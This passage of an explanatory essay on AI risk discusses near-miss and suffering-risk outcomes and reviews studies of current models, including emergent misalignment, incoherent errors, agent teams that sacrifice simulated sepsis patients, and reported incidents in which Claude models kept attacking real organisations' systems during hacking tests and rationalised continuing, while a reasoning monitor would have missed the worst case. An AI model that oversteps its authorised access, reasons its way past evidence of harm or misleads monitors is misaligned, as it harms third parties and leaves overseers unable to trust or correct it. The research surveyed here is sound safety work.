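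The essay also gives reasons to doubt that near misses are worse overall than a paperclip maximiser. An AI with a distorted idea of happiness might still know enough to avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in agony if that helped it make paperclips. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer conscious minds than a fully aligned one would.

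### The danger of getting halfway

A near miss has almost no chance of happening if nobody tries to align AI, and no chance if alignment succeeds perfectly, so the risk must peak somewhere in between. The next table uses invented figures to show how this could affect the value of partial progress. A paperclip outcome is worth 0 and success is worth 100.

| Progress on alignment | Paperclips | Near miss | Success | Expected value if a near miss is worth −50 | Expected value if it is worth −500 |
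|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 60% | 20% | 20% | 10 | −80 |
| Nearly complete | 10% | 10% | 80% | 75 | 30 |

Every step forward helps if the near miss is the milder one, but if it is the worse one, partial progress is worse than none, although continuing to near-completion is still best. The −500 could represent a much worse future, or the same future judged by someone who gives suffering ten times the weight. Someone who gave happiness no weight would consider no progress the best option, provided that the paperclip maximiser itself caused no suffering.

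Nobody knows where on this curve current research lies. The essay therefore suggests working on avoiding near misses instead of increasing or reducing alignment research as a whole. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, recommends keeping AI designs far from any that would lead to an outcome worse than everyone dying quickly and paperclips filling the universe. One way to do this is never to give an AI a complete description of human values. If someone reversed the goal of an AI built only to design good batteries, it would design terrible batteries, but it would have no description of what humans find horrible.

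This advice is in tension with the argument that value is fragile. An AI that will shape the whole future seems to need nearly all of our values, but the risk of a near miss would be lowest for an AI with as few of them as possible. The advice and the argument are compatible only if the first powerful systems have limited jobs and leave the larger decisions to people.

Sotala and Gloor propose a backup goal that would take over if the main one failed a safety check. It should be simple and modest, so that there is less to get wrong. They warn that if the backup goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to force the system to obey them.

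The risk would remain even if the technical work fully succeeded. People might use obedient AI to be cruel, or might spread wildlife to other planets without considering how most wild animals live. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, published in July 2026, argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make its moral failings permanent. The usual example is factory farming, which kills about 70 billion land animals a year even though few people want animals to suffer.

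### How likely these futures are

Soares puts the chance of a future about as bad as physics allows below half a per cent in every scenario. Under misaligned AI, he also puts the chance of milder dystopias below half a per cent. He argues that the very worst outcomes require something to work actively against human values. Even aliens whose preferred universe we would like less than an empty one would be far from wanting the exact opposite of what we want.

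Greenblatt thinks an AI that picked up odd preferences about humans in training could create a "somewhat net negative" universe, though probably one much less bad than an AI could create by trying to cause suffering. He doesn't give this outcome a separate probability.

Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that suffering risks are about as probable as extinction. The center's later guide says that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction, and its 2026 agenda says that no particular path stands out as likely. These claims are partly compatible, because Sotala and Gloor's definition also covers happy civilisations in which a tiny minority suffers. This broad definition makes suffering risks more probable, but it includes many that would not be worse than extinction.

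The main reason for optimism is that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor cite one writer's view that people are "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farms if they could grow meat more cheaply from cells. They also cite the researcher Carl Shulman's argument about civilisations that use some of their resources to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible. If 1 per cent went to pleasure and 0.1 per cent to suffering, and both were equally easy to produce, there would be ten times as much pleasure as suffering. Even a slight tendency towards kindness could then determine which was greater overall. But anyone who gave suffering more than ten times the weight of pleasure would still consider this future worse than nothing.

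But efficient systems aren't always humane. Bostrom imagines a world of uploaded minds that work without rest, and points out that anxious minds might be more productive than happy ones. Sotala and Gloor add that technology has repeatedly created new kinds of suffering while relieving old ones, as when better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible.

Even a very small chance of the worst possible future could matter. If that future were 250 times as bad as the best is good, a 0.4 per cent chance of it would cancel out a certainty of the best, while a 0.004 per cent chance would cancel out only a 1 per cent chance of the best. Soares's estimate of less than half a per cent is consistent with both 0.4 and 0.004 per cent, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between them.

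## What existing AI systems suggest about the examples

No existing AI system is a superintelligence, so today's systems can't show what a superintelligence would do. But the standard examples rest on assumptions about how trained systems behave, and researchers can test some of those assumptions on existing systems.

### Consistent preferences

A paperclip maximiser could rank any two futures by counting paperclips. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models rank futures consistently. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had 23 models choose between two at a time. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any tendency to pick the first option.

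They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The predicted chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

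The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models also contradicted themselves less. Choices made by coin toss would form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three options. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

No developer would have asked for some of these rankings. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Compared with smaller models, larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their values changed a lot, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. But they were also more averse to coercive power, which fits the thesis less well. Mazeika and colleagues say that none of this shows models actively resisting changes to their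 values.

A model choosing between imaginary futures doesn't have to act on its choice, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to start work on whatever task they chose. Preferences were again more consistent in more capable models. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a job more often when it was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. According to the fitted scores, they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time.

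However, a model can rank outcomes consistently without having a single goal, just as someone can have settled opinions about thousands of foods without devoting their life to any of them. A consistent ranking also doesn't show whether the model will work toward the outcomes it ranks highly.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, which predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to build it. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the writing without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

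| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the work written with the change |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, instead of one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to try hard | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. If a paperclip maximiser had been offered more paperclips and believed the offer, it would have done its best work to get them. These models may not have believed the offers, but they didn't ignore them, since their work got worse when success would pay for something harmful.

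The wording of a problem can also affect a model's answer more than its content does. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) put the same voting problem to 82 models in two logically equivalent ways. The models chose one option 4.3 per cent of the time under the first wording and 68.8 per cent under the second. An agent with one fixed goal would have answered both versions the same way if it noticed they were equivalent.

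### Consistent errors and scattered ones

When a capable model does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

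error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance measures how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose a room should be at 20 degrees. A thermostat that always holds it at 23 has a squared error of 3² = 9, all of it from bias. One that holds it at 25 half the time and 19 the other half averages 22, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 9. Variance makes up 9/13, or 69 per cent, of its average squared error. Hägele and colleagues call this share the incoherence of the error.

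Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were, even for repeated attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent errors on the hardest questions, though this trend was noisy. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

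This counts against the paperclip maximiser as a picture of those models, though stronger ones have since overtaken them all. It is weaker evidence about future systems, because incoherence measures variance as a share of total error, so it can rise while total error falls. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to reduce variance. Averaging 16 independent settings of the erratic thermostat would cut its variance from 9 to about 0.6 but leave its bias² at 4, so most of the remaining error would be consistent. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged a model's answers, though they point out that an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

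The researchers also knew the right answers to the tasks they used. They write that if developers train a system towards a badly chosen objective, consistent error could come to dominate as the system gets better. Their experiments didn't test this possibility, which is the danger in the paperclip factory example.

### Training that changes more than intended

The squiggle reading of the paperclip example depends on training producing goals that nobody intended. The closest laboratory evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behaviour on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and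 advocated eradicating humanity, all in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with unpopular tastes in art and music. They disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that models learn to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text they first train on, and that the narrow training makes them act like a villain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found patterns of activity in four models that corresponded to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening single patterns made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

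Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model turns into a different character. Before training, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data in the model's internal representation. After training, the models gave the most harmful answers to the questions closest to that data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When the researchers told a model to act like a villain, distance made no difference. When they rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

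Both groups could be partly right, since training might strengthen a villainous pattern mainly for questions like those in the training data. If Li and colleagues are right, though, developers may be able to predict where bad training will do damage, which the squiggle story implies they can't.

The measurements are crude. Many studies judge a model on fewer than ten questions, and most report a single overall rate. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets, and for 12 of these they also trained the models on good answers to the same prompts. Training on the good answers produced almost no misalignment, so the test questions alone don't explain the misalignment that followed harmful training. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave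 in quite different ways. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

These experiments support the claim that training can instil something other than what was intended. In most of them, however, researchers chose harmful data on purpose, and giving vicious answers doesn't mean a model has adopted a long-term goal. The behavior also resembles human malice, not the pursuit of squiggles, so it is closer to the cruel AI that the Center on Long-Term Risk worries about than to the indifferent AI in most takeover stories.

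### Finishing the task anyway

Minsky's prover takes over the Earth's resources because it needs them for a task someone gave it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that resemble this on a very small scale. During tests of their hacking skills, its Claude models were told they had no access to the internet, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

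In July, after a first look at three of the incidents, the company described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying that everything around them was simulated. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its statements. It now attributed the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment. These were recklessness, meaning that the models kept trying to solve their task even when this could do harm, and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

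The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators reran it from various points, making it clearer each time that the systems were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. When investigators added signs that it didn't have permission, it attacked much less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, stopped as soon as it realised where it was, but continued in most reruns.

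Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. In *AI 2027* and the story of Sable, by contrast, the AI has its own aims and hides them. The models' behavior was closer to the paperclip factory, although they only tried to finish the exercise. Mythos 5 looked for money it needed for its next step, which is a small example of instrumental convergence.

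The lack of concealment is less reassuring than it seems, because a model that misleads itself can also mislead its overseers without planning to. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at risk. There was also weak evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote didn't always match its internal state.

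Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has given METR access to investigate independently.

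### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved teams

According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its user wanted. Researchers can't test that in a laboratory, but they can test the underlying idea that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single models across 12 tasks.

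Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the reason. In one experiment, a model was asked to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model worked either alone or as a team of nine copies, with one manager and eight programmers. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases while keeping the average cost at $1,000 or less.

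The system couldn't meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to see which one it would give up. The test included 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, or about 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and no more than about five for the weakest two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, three points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it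 will behave in a team on another.

Much of the problem on the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave things to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three differences. Diffusion of responsibility explained the results for the news recommender less well.

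Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safety required.

All the models came from Anthropic. Because the two goals conflicted, a team that missed more patients also spent less, so some people might call the result a harsher trade-off rather than a failure. On gradual disempowerment, the study supports the claim that aligning each system separately isn't enough. But these agents had no competitors, nobody lost any influence, and the researchers could fix the team by rewriting its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which anyone who appoints a safety lead falls behind competitors who don't.

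### Does human text produce human values?

Most of these failures have human counterparts. People also put off dull work, avoid giving bad news, explain away inconvenient evidence and assume a colleague will deal with the problem. Some writers conclude from this that systems trained on human text will have roughly human values, so that even their failures will be recognisable and a paperclip maximiser is very unlikely.

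They first argue that different models trained on similar data tend to learn similar concepts, and that these look increasingly like ours. For example, image classifiers were once easy to fool with changes to a picture too small for a person to notice. Researchers have since trained classifiers that are harder to fool, and the changes that still fool them make sense to people, such as altering a handwritten digit until it looks like another. Preferences seem to converge too. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preference rankings became more alike as the models became more capable, and suspect that overlapping training data is the reason.

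One optimist estimated the chance that AI successors would have each of six traits, including consciousness, care for one another and something like boredom. Multiplying these estimates gave about a 46 per cent chance that they would have all six. Multiplying the chances that each trait would be missing gave a 0.00004 per cent chance that they would have none, which the optimist took as the chance of the paperclip outcome. That is far too low, because multiplying assumes the traits are independent, and whatever made an AI indifferent to others might easily remove several at once. A paperclip maximiser could also have some of the traits, since it would need to keep learning and might run as many cooperating copies.

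Critics reply, as they did to the objection about an obedient paperclip factory, that understanding values is different from holding them. Real systems now provide some evidence of this difference. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing during a business simulation, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, but its choices suggest that it does. Models can also agree with one another and all be wrong by human standards.

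Training on text is also only the first stage. Developers then reward models for succeeding at tasks, and the models learn from their own attempts. This second stage can reinforce accidental habits, and its results are less uniform. The more it shapes a system's behaviour, the less we can infer about the system's goals from the human origin of its concepts.

The list of familiar failures may also be misleading, because researchers mostly test for faults they can name. The judges in these experiments score answers for qualities such as deception or cruelty. These tests could all miss a preference that doesn't correspond to any human vice. So there is good evidence that current models have many human-like dispositions, but much weaker evidence that they have no others.

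### Human values carried too far

Even an AI that learned its values from us could cause a bad outcome. Suppose a superintelligence learns from human writing that people rank themselves above animals, usually because humans are more intelligent, make art, and have richer experiences. It then notices that it could create beings who exceed us in all these ways as much as we exceed a squirrel. If it applied our reasons consistently, it would rank those beings above us. If each counted for as much as 1,000 people, nine million of them would outweigh everyone now alive.

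The AI might give the new beings the land and energy we live on without hating anyone, just as people plan a dam without adding up the losses of the squirrels in the valley. Tests on everyday cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same system could give sensible answers about whether to save a child or a puppy and how much to spend on a hospital.

Human morality also includes rules against killing people for the benefit of others, and an AI that learned from human writing could pick those up. The rules would forbid a massacre, but it is less clear whether they would require an AI to keep setting resources aside for humans when it could use them for beings it considers more valuable. If the AI gave those resources to new beings instead, the outcome would plainly be a catastrophe on a person-affecting view, though someone who judges the whole reachable universe might consider the new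 beings worthy successors.

One proposed safeguard is to count all beings above a certain level equally. This would keep humans from being outranked, but the AI might fill the universe with as many minds as possible just above that level. It would also have to decide whether two minds that merge count as one, and whether a mind that splits counts as two.

A more direct remedy is to give the AI a specific commitment to humanity's survival, much as a nation defends its citizens without proving that they are worth more than anyone else. This would protect people alive today better than an impartial rule would. But it fits poorly with the cosmopolitan values that Soares defends, and the AI's designers would still have to define who counts as human once people can copy and alter their own minds.
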